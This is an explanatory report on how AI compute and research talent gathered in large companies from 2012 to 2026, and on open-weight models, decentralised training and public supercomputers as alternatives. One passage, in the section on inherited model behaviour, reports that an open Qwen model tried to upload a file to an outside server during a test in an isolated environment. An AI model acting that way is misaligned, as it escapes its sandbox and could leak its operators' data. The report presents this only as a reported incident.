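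The $5.6 million excludes most of the cost of becoming able to train such a model. DeepSeek says in its report that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying chips. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, nearly 300 times the reported training cost. That estimate is uncertain, and it overstates the cost of V3 because the servers were also used to serve customers and train other models. A newcomer would need far more than $5.6 million to repeat the work, but probably much less than $1.6 billion.

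In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model based on V3 that works through problems step by step, and its app became the most downloaded in the United States. Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion on 27 January because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. No cloud company had a claim on DeepSeek's revenue, and no investor could demand a new corporate structure. But DeepSeek depended on one founder's willingness to keep paying, and on A100 chips that High-Flyer had bought before the American export controls of October 2022. A Chinese group that started a year later with the same money could not legally have bought them.

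## How computing power and researchers gathered in a few companies, 2012 to 2026

In 2012, ten years before those export controls, University of Toronto students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, won ImageNet, the world's main image-recognition contest, with a network called AlexNet. Programs had five guesses to name the main object in each photograph. The team's entry, which combined several versions of the network, failed on 15.3% of the photographs, while the runner-up failed on 26.2%. Training one version took five to six days on two Nvidia graphics cards that gamers could buy for about $500 each. An H100 could do the same number of operations, roughly 5 × 10¹⁷, in about 20 minutes.

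The three researchers formed a company, which Google bought in 2013, reportedly for $44 million. Hinton worked at Google for ten years and left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on his employer. By then, hardly any university could train a leading language model on its own equipment.

### Who gained and lost after 2012

Few computer scientists had expected a neural network trained on graphics cards to win by so much. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, used that surprise as a natural experiment. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, some on AI and others on subjects such as software engineering. They weighted the non-AI conferences so that their combined trend matched that of the AI conferences before 2012. They then used the combined trend after 2012 to estimate what would have happened to AI conferences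 without deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this estimate predicted. Universities ranked in the world's top 50 published 40 more, while those ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer. Firms chose their university partners mainly from the top 50, so the universities that most needed access to a firm's chips were the least likely to get it through a partnership.

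These are differences from an estimate, so a lower-ranked university could have published more than before and still have fallen short of its estimate. The study is better evidence of who gained than of why. Ahmed and Wahed compared the words in the papers and found that large firms wrote more about deep learning than either group of universities, which fits their view that compute was part of the cause. But elite universities also had more money and better-connected staff than lower-ranked ones, which could also explain their gains.

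In 2023, Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* that about 70% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford University's AI Index gives similar figures for new PhDs. The share going to companies rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, while the share going to universities fell from 42% to 20%, according to the Chinese technology site ifanr's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026).

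Besiroglu and colleagues studied 650 notable models, defined as highly cited, historically important or the best of their time. Among the quarter that used the most compute for their period, university laboratories' share fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one. Most of the others came from collaborations or other kinds of institution. According to the AI Index for 2025, industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024.

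The same researchers compared the hardware used in 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference. Teams with company authors used hardware that was five times as powerful on average, and about 30% of these teams had better hardware than the best-equipped university team. Some company teams had no more than a typical university team, so the gap in averages comes largely from a minority of very big projects.

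Research topics also shifted. Across 25 subfields, a 10% rise in the use of words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" was associated with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers from purely academic teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.8%. Academics could still choose their subjects, but fewer subjects were practical for them to study.

### How university and company research differ

Hao and colleagues' count for 2022 to 2024 confirms that universities still write most AI papers. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether university papers contribute something that company papers don't. It sorts hundreds of thousands of conference papers from 1995 to 2020 by whether their authors worked in universities, companies or both.

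Papers published by company teams in 2015 were 74% more likely than academic papers to be among the most cited 10% five years later. Academic teams did more unusual work, judged by how rarely other papers cite the same combinations of sources. In 2020 the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high on this measure as the median company paper. Company teams also cited one another more than expected, while academic teams cited company and academic papers more evenly.

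An unusual reference list is a weak sign of a good idea, since a confused paper can have one too. But the result suggests that academics were using their freedom, and weren't just doing the same work as the companies with fewer resources. Papers by mixed teams had the most citations, though this advantage disappeared after Liang and colleagues adjusted for team size and subfield. These papers were no more unusual than the companies' own.

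*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) examined about 9,250 papers with published code and reached a compatible result. Purely academic teams still differed from companies in how they chose questions and maintained software. Mixed teams behaved more like companies, and both their papers and their code did better. A professor who joins a company project may therefore gain readers but lose some control over the question. However, the academics who joined may already have shared the company's interests.

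### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Another Epoch AI summary gives a rise from about 60% to two-thirds, so the exact share is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone has about a quarter of the total, or 5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies together have just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad.

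The 71% share leaves few suppliers for a group that has to rent. Meta had no cloud business in 2025, so only four of the five were options. The main alternatives are "neoclouds", smaller and newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. Epoch AI thinks they are probably the most important owners after the hyperscalers. But some of their chips reach customers through a hyperscaler. Microsoft, for example, rents computing from neoclouds and then rents it out again, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

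The companies that train the leading models use much less than 71%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has these estimates for December 2025:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
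| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The middle estimates for the five laboratories add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total in operation at that point at about 16 million, if chips are installed one quarter after they are sold. The five laboratories would then have 38%. If installation takes two quarters, the world total drops to about 12 million and their share could be around half. The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, because neither company says how it divides its chips between AI research and other work.

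So at least half the world's AI compute was probably used for something else, such as choosing posts and advertisements for social media, running open-weight models or serving smaller developers. Very little of it was unused, so a small group has to outbid another user, even though it needs only a tiny amount. A thousand groups renting 64 H100s each would use 0.4% of the compute in operation.

Independent researchers bid for computing power in the same market as companies that rent entire data centres. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1, which has computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of a second site. Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause of that year's shortage and of a rise of about 30% in rental prices by May. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a one-year H100 rental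 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. November's price of $2.95 is roughly back to the 2023 level. Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin, so an equivalent hour may cost DeepMind less than $1. This rough estimate suggests that an outsider pays about three times as much for the same computation.

The leading laboratories' share of the world's compute may also grow. OpenAI had about 17 times as much compute at the end of 2025 as two years earlier. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their stock every year while the world total triples. Within five years they would have about 80%, though everyone else would still have almost fifty times as much compute as at the start. An independent group could therefore run far larger experiments than today and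 still fall further behind the frontier. Epoch doubts that growth at this rate can last, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year.

### Why researchers leave universities

Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, worries about losing staff to companies that offer computing power, data and shares that may soon be publicly traded, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). Computer science departments have had this concern for much longer than business schools. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 for industry jobs and 62 to found start-ups, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*.

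The best evidence on pay comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which matched the publications of 42,000 American AI researchers to Census Bureau records of jobs and earnings. It counts everyone outside a university as working in industry, including staff of nonprofit laboratories. Industry's share of the researchers rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The earnings threshold for the top 1% of researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, after adjusting for inflation. The threshold for academics rose from $301,000 to $392,000.

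The pay gap has probably widened since. Heath (2026), in *The fight to keep AI research in the open*, puts pay in the laboratories at more than ten times university pay, up from two or three times a decade ago, though he doesn't say whose salaries he is comparing. In an extreme case, Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*), more than a hundred times what the top academics in Akcigit and colleagues' study earned.

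The share of academic AI researchers leaving for industry each year rose from about 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% by 2021. Most of the rise came from people under 40. After 2017, the share of researchers under 40 moving each year to large companies at least 20 years old rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share moving to all other employers stayed at 2.6%. Google turned 20 in 2018, so some of this increase may only reflect its entry into the older category. Still, young researchers were not mainly leaving to start their own small companies.

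Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left universities for industry with researchers of the same age and field who changed universities. Three years later, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers and earning 63% more. They also had over six times as many patents, though from a very low base. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar authors whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. They estimate that such moves reduce the number of published papers by about 1,000 a year in AI and 2,000 in other areas of computer science. A university group that produces a widely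 read paper therefore gains influence but also becomes more likely to lose the person who wrote it.

Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian, two business researchers, suspect that large firms hire some people mainly to keep them away from rivals. *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes their paper and includes an old warning from the economist Ronald Coase that his colleagues blame monopoly whenever they don't understand a business practice. The fall in published papers could reflect either hoarding of researchers or ordinary secret work. The rise in patents fits secret work better, because idle researchers would be unlikely to invent more.

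Both pay studies use data that end by 2021, before ChatGPT. The movement of researchers to companies seems to have accelerated since then, although the evidence is mostly lists of names. In July 2026 The Information listed computer scientists from leading universities who had joined AI companies that year. Zhang Yaqi's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* repeats some of the names: Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of Illinois went to Meta, Maissam Barkeshli went to Anthropic, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on leave. One of Koyejo's doctoral students had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. ifanr reports that The Atlantic counted at least 80 current or former professors at four AI companies.

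The companies now recruit beyond computer science. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won mathematics' most prestigious prize in July 2026 and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reports that Google and Anthropic had also hired three leading economics professors since May to study AI's effect on jobs. Some observers fear that company money will affect how the economists approach their research. Governments will read this research when they decide how to respond to AI, and the companies employing the economists have an interest in what governments decide.

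Researchers also move between AI companies, as Shazeer did. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes rivals that invest in one another, use the same cloud providers and hire from the same small pool. Lilian Weng, for example, left OpenAI, co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, and was reportedly returning to OpenAI in August 2026.

### Why some researchers stay

Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information that professors are supposed to spend time in industry and bring what they learn back to their students. But he expects most colleagues now on leave at AI companies to stay there, because it would be hard to give up such powerful resources and return to graduate students with very little equipment. Higher university salaries alone might therefore not bring people back.

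In the past, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta often let established academics keep a part-time university post so they could continue training students. Academics interviewed for Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) disagreed about whether such arrangements had become rarer. One at New York University had received many offers from industry and said his commitments to the university came first.

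Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas give a more political reason for staying outside the labs. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), they argue that knowledge of the most advanced AI is collecting in a "Silicon Tower". Laboratory staff work with models months ahead of anything the public can use. If everyone who understands these systems works for the companies that build them, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern them. Neither man trains large models for a living, so by staying outside they give up less access to essential equipment than Gonzalez would.

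Sanders and Schneier don't want universities to compete on pay. In *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, the version of their essay on Schneier's website, they warn against raising money from the billionaires behind the technology companies to pay a few stars. They would prefer a broad scientific system in which junior researchers can also do well. A university that took their advice would keep more of its autonomy but lose some of its best-known people.

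### Methods from small groups that large developers adopted

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and reward), argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods able to use more compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. A group with eight chips can still have something to offer a company with a million. Several methods that large developers use came from people with very little hardware, so people are wrong when they shorten Sutton's argument to the claim that only scale matters.

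Tri Dao, Dan Fu and three colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo released FlashAttention in 2022. It splits the attention calculation into blocks small enough for a chip's fastest memory, so the chip never writes the full table of comparisons between tokens to slower memory. The result is the same as with standard attention, but the calculation is faster, and the memory it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of that length. PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use, added it the next year, and engineers from Nvidia and Meta helped write the third version. Dao became a professor at Princeton and chief scientist of Together AI, a smaller cloud company. Fu became a professor in San Diego and also works with Together AI.

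Direct preference optimisation came from Stanford in 2023. It shows a language model pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, and adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to a frozen copy of the model. The usual method, which trained a second model to predict people's preferences and then applied reinforcement learning, took more computing power and often went wrong. Meta's engineers tried both for Llama 3 and chose the Stanford method because it needed less computing power and worked better. Of the three students who led the work, Eric Mitchell joined OpenAI, Archit Sharma joined Google DeepMind, and Rafael Rafailov later worked at Thinking Machines Lab. Two of their professors, Chelsea Finn and Stefano Ermon, co-founded companies. Ermon had also worked on FlashAttention.

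Keller Jordan, then working outside the large laboratories, introduced the Muon optimiser in October 2024 with a few collaborators. An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Muon rescales the planned change to each layer so that it is about equally strong in every direction, which stops a few directions from dominating. Jordan tested it in an informal contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100s. One run took 25 minutes and would cost about $10 at November 2026 prices. He described the method in a blog post and soon joined OpenAI.

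An older example comes from Su Jianlin, then at Zhuiyi Technology, a small company in Shenzhen. In 2021 he and his colleagues published a method for encoding each token's position in a text by rotating the numbers that represent the token. Meta's Llama models and many others use it. Su later moved to Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers.

These cases refute the claim that only scale matters, but not Sutton's original argument, because all four are general methods that work with large amounts of compute. They are also successes picked with hindsight, and nobody has counted the methods from small groups that large developers ignored. Developers of closed models rarely disclose which methods they use, so much of the evidence of adoption comes from companies that release weights.

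Such ideas do not close the gap either. A method that halves the compute needed for training frees four chips for a group with eight, and 50,000 for a company with 100,000. Small groups may also need a large developer to show that an idea works at full scale. Jordan's contest could not show whether Muon would help with models thousands of times larger. In February 2025 Moonshot's researchers, Su among them, reported that with two adjustments Muon needed only about half the training compute of the standard optimiser. That July the company released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a version of Muon.

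## Open models, shared training and public computing, 2020 to 2026

Moonshot published Kimi K2's weights, so a group with a few rented servers could run and alter a trillion-parameter model that it could never have afforded to train. Other groups have built their own models on borrowed chips, pooled computers over the internet or applied for time on public supercomputers. All these groups still depend on someone else, but a company that has given away a model has less control over a group's next experiment than the owner of the computers used to run it.

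### Volunteers and a French supercomputer

In July 2020, soon after OpenAI announced its 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, several programmers on the chat service Discord set out to build a version anyone could download. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as a service and could refuse any user. The volunteers called themselves EleutherAI. They assembled the Pile, about 825 gigabytes of training text, and released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in 2021 and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, in February 2022. Google lent the chips for GPT-J through a programme for researchers, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided the chips for GPT-NeoX.

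EleutherAI never trained a model as large as GPT-3, but others used its software and data. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used EleutherAI's testing software for its public ranking of those models. Meta trained its first LLaMA model partly on books from the Pile, EleutherAI's text dataset. Many of the books were pirated, which led to legal trouble, and the website hosting them took them down in 2023 after a Danish rights group complained.

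In 2023 EleutherAI became a nonprofit with paid staff and donations from AI companies. Leo Gao, one of its founders, had already joined OpenAI. The group also released Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. It published 154 saved copies of each model from different points in training. Researchers can use these to find out when a model learned a particular fact, which they can't do with the finished weights alone.

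A much larger group formed around Hugging Face in 2021. More than 1,000 researchers joined its BigScience project, and French public research bodies gave them time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris. Between March and July 2022 they used 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that could write in 46 human languages. It read 366 billion tokens, so the usual rule gives:

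6 × (1.76 × 10¹¹) × (3.66 × 10¹¹) = 3.9 × 10²³ operations

Training BLOOM took slightly more compute than OpenAI had used for GPT-3 two years earlier. The researchers chose the languages and the data themselves, but the grant fixed the size of the model. One of their papers was called *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* Eight months after BLOOM came out, OpenAI released GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took 54 times as much compute as BLOOM.

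### Meta's releases

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied and agreed not to use it commercially. Within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. In March a Stanford group spent less than $600 training the smallest version to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. BLOOM had needed a public grant thousands of times that amount. Most small groups then chose to adapt existing models, which was cheaper than training their own from scratch.

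Meta made Llama 2 free for most businesses in July 2023, but it was still well behind the closed models. Its largest version scored 39.9 points on SemiAnalysis's combination of four benchmarks, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 closed that gap a year later, and in December 2024 DeepSeek's V3 came within two points of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

Meta then changed course and kept Muse Spark, its main model of April 2026, closed. On 15 October it released the weights of a version with extra safety training, described in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them for each token, and runs on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory.

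The licence has conditions that a hobbyist might overlook. Nathan Lambert explains in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) that products must display the words "Built with Muse", and that a company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement before it can deploy the model. Users must also accept Meta's rules on permitted uses. The licence allows internal research, but its terms extend to the model's outputs and to models derived from it, so it is unclear whether anyone can safely use its text to train another model. Lambert, who has worked on competing open models, expects many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. A university group can probably accept that risk, but a small company seeking investors may not want to rely on Meta choosing not to enforce the terms.

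### Weights without the recipe

Downloading a model's weights is like getting a compiled program without its source code. The user can run and modify the model but can't see how the developer made it. The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since the 1990s, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked 16 notable "open" releases and found that none provided the required information about training data.

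The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, has released its OLMo models since February 2024 with their training text, code, logs and copies saved during training. Ai2 also built a tool that finds passages in the training text that match the model's output. Llama's training text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether a Llama model derived a correct answer or memorized it. The largest OLMo model of 2025 had only 32 billion parameters. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation promised Ai2 $75 million to build open models for science, and the chip company Nvidia promised $77 million, about half of the total.

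Marin, the project behind the 32-billion-parameter model by Koyejo's student, is open even while a model is training. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the project began at Stanford and joined the nonprofit Open Athena, where its full-time staff grew from one to ten in a year. In August 2026 the team started training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. Anyone can follow the error curve, read the engineers' discussions and compare the results with predictions the team published in advance. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) describes how the engineers first trained four small models, using about 1% of the planned compute. They found an irregularity that could have ruined the main run, the kind of finding a company would normally keep to itself, and changed the training method to prevent it.

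Marin's 535-billion-parameter training run uses 792 of Nvidia's newer chips and about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The same number of operations on H100s would cost about $5.5 million at November's price. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, donated the computing, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Marin's ten staff members make and publish the design decisions, but they can't pay for another run of this size themselves.

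### How far open models are behind

In 2026 the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Lambert wrote in October that without two new American releases, more than 20 Chinese models would have been better than the best Western one. Chinese models are also widely used on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that handled the most text there in August had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably use open models more than most people do.

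Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026 the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed one. Epoch combined many benchmarks into a single index. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open model and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag was the number of days since that date, and Epoch averaged it over the period.

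The result depends on what "significantly better" means. The researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these trials, which is a lenient test. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but the uncertainty in both scores is larger than the difference between them. When the researchers required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

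Epoch AI also gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones, and the comparison leaves out unreleased closed models. Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months in October 2025, so the gap may have grown slightly since then.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer estimate based on a different index. On 3 December, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. Epoch AI's average includes these waits between releases, so it is not comparable with a release-day figure like Kimi's 64 days.

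Three or four months is a surprisingly short lag given the difference in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which xAI had released six months earlier and trained with perhaps 86 times as much compute, though the Grok figure is speculative. American officials and companies attribute part of the Chinese developers' progress to distillation. Kimi K2.5's training would cost about $12 million at November's prices, which is cheap for a company but too expensive for nearly every independent group.

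### What happens when the releases stop

Most independent work on capable models therefore starts from something a company has given away. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) explains some of the companies' motives. He points out that a company can profit from free software if it owns something that the software makes more valuable. Amazon, for example, rents out computers that people use to run open models. He also notes that ambitious researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputations.

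These motives can change. Alibaba's Qwen models were among the most widely used open models, but Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) reports that the company kept the weights of its new flagship private in November 2026. Three months earlier, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) had reported that large commercial users of the next open version would have to share revenue with the company. Meta had moved in the opposite direction a month before Alibaba's launch. A group that planned a three-year project around either company's releases would have misjudged that company's release policy at least once.

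Alibaba can't take back the model weights people already have. A researcher who studies how a model represents facts can keep working on the same weights for years, and may prefer that to a company's service that changes without notice. This gives the researcher more autonomy than a customer of a closed model has. Old weights are less useful to a group whose work matters only if its model is close to the frontier. If every developer stopped releasing weights today and closed models kept improving, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about 15 months behind the frontier in a year.

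A group that starts from someone else's model also inherits whatever the developer trained into it. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Stan doesn't report why. Without the training data, outsiders would struggle to tell whether such behaviour was deliberate, accidental or a misunderstanding of the task.

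Competition among the companies that release models currently protects small groups better than any promise does. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Meta and Amazon have all released large models, and outsiders would be left with nothing new only if all five stopped at about the same time. That could happen if they all found open release unprofitable, or if governments restricted it.

### Training spread over the internet

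People who don't want to wait for a company to release a model can combine their own computers to train one. The main obstacle is communication between the computers. Normally, each chip processes different text and works out how the model's weights should change, then the chips average their results before the next step. A training run has tens of thousands of steps or more, so the chips are usually in one building with extremely fast connections.

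Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a way to exchange results far less often in *DiLoCo* (2023), short for "distributed low-communication". It works like this:

1. Every participating site receives the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for several hundred steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts the old weights from its new ones to find the total change it has made.
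4. The sites average their changes.
5. A second optimiser applies the average to the shared model. It also takes earlier updates into account, so that the model keeps moving in directions that have been consistently useful.
6. Every site receives the updated model and starts again.

Suppose three sites start with the same weight, 1.00, and train separately until their copies reach 1.20, 1.10 and 0.90. The changes are +0.20, +0.10 and −0.10, which average about +0.07. In the simplest version, the shared weight becomes about 1.07, and all three sites continue training from there.

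Sites that train a model together wait much less for the network if they exchange results less often. As a rough example, a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 160 seconds. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange results after every step, they are waiting 94% of the time. If they exchange results every 500 steps, they wait 160 seconds after every 5,000 seconds of training, or about 3% of the time.

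The idea comes from federated learning, which Google researchers developed in the 2010s to improve phone software without collecting private data. Each phone trained a small model on its owner's data and sent back only the changes to the model. DiLoCo becomes the original federated method if its second optimiser only applies the average of the sites' changes. One difference is that each DiLoCo site keeps its optimiser's state between rounds, as *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) explains.

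With longer gaps between exchanges, the copies move further apart as they train on different text, and the average of their changes becomes a poorer approximation of closely coordinated training. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the method's central limitation. Participants therefore have to weigh the time saved by less frequent exchanges against the loss in quality.

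*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that researchers had trained models with up to 10 billion parameters in this general way, with up to 500 times less communication. The best-known 10-billion-parameter model is INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect and about 30 contributors trained on three continents in late 2024. It took about 6 × 10²² operations. In March 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B described a much larger run, in which strangers could join and leave as they liked while software checked the quality of their updates. The model had 72 billion parameters and read about 1.1 trillion tokens:

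6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²³ operations

This was the largest run of its kind at the time. It used slightly more compute than BLOOM had four years earlier, but about 1/140 of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5 and roughly 1/1,000 of what it estimates for Grok 4. Those two models date from the summer of 2025, so the gap with the newest models is probably wider.

Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs over the internet was growing about 20-fold a year. If compute for frontier models grows fivefold a year, the gap between the two shrinks by a factor of four each year, and a thousandfold gap would take about five years to close. Epoch AI considers training over the internet technically possible even at frontier scale, but doubts that organisers will gather enough chips this decade. Chip owners can usually rent out their chips, which gives them a strong reason not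 to donate them.

Large companies can use the same methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that the methods help hyperscalers link distant data centres and help volunteers train a model that no one organisation controls. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a hypothetical run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, drawing ten gigawatts in total. A company might split a run this way because no single place could supply that much electricity.

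Prime Intellect's next steps show how tempting it is to use other people's resources. For INTELLECT-3, in November 2025, the company used 512 connected chips and started from an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Zhipu. The result was far more capable than INTELLECT-1, but the company had given up the scattered computers and the training from scratch that had made INTELLECT-1 independent.

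### Publicly funded computers

A national supercomputer can offer researchers thousands of fast, connected chips outside the commercial market. In January 2023, a US government task force proposed a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Congress did not provide that money. The National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later with existing public machines and donations from companies, including $30 million in technology from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. By the summer of 2025, the pilot had served more than 400 research teams.

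Researchers and teachers at American universities, nonprofits and public laboratories can apply to the pilot, as can some small companies with federal grants. Reviewers decide who gets computing time. The first call was for work on safe and trustworthy AI, so the government influenced the choice of topics without dictating it. Government priorities can also change. In April 2025 the foundation cancelled hundreds of active research grants, including some for projects on misinformation, because they no longer matched its priorities. Those grants provided money, but allocating chip-hours involves the same kind of decision.

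Europe has built larger public machines. JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips closely related to the H100, and the European Union and Germany share its cost and computing time. Academics apply for time through scientific review, and the EU's "AI factories" also give start-ups and small companies free computing time on European machines. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips of the same kind, and Switzerland's Alps, where Apertus was trained, has 10,752. Together the three machines have about 40,000 chips, equal to roughly 2% of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025. AI researchers share these machines with climate scientists, chemists and physicists.

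In February 2025 the European Commission announced plans for several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. Each would hold less than a tenth as many chips as Anthropic was using ten months later. But public machines can already support very large models. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes how free software made it practical to train a model with about a trillion parameters on shared European computers, something engineers had thought unworkable.

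| Model | Who supplied the chips | Training compute (operations) | Share of GPT-5's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Contributors over the internet | 6 × 10²² | 0.1% |
| BLOOM (2022) | French public bodies | 3.9 × 10²³ | 0.6% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Contributors over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.7% |
| Marin 535B (2026, planned) | The Huang foundation | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Moonshot | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 9% |
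| Apertus 70B (2025) | The Swiss public | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 10% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | OpenAI and its suppliers | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 100% |

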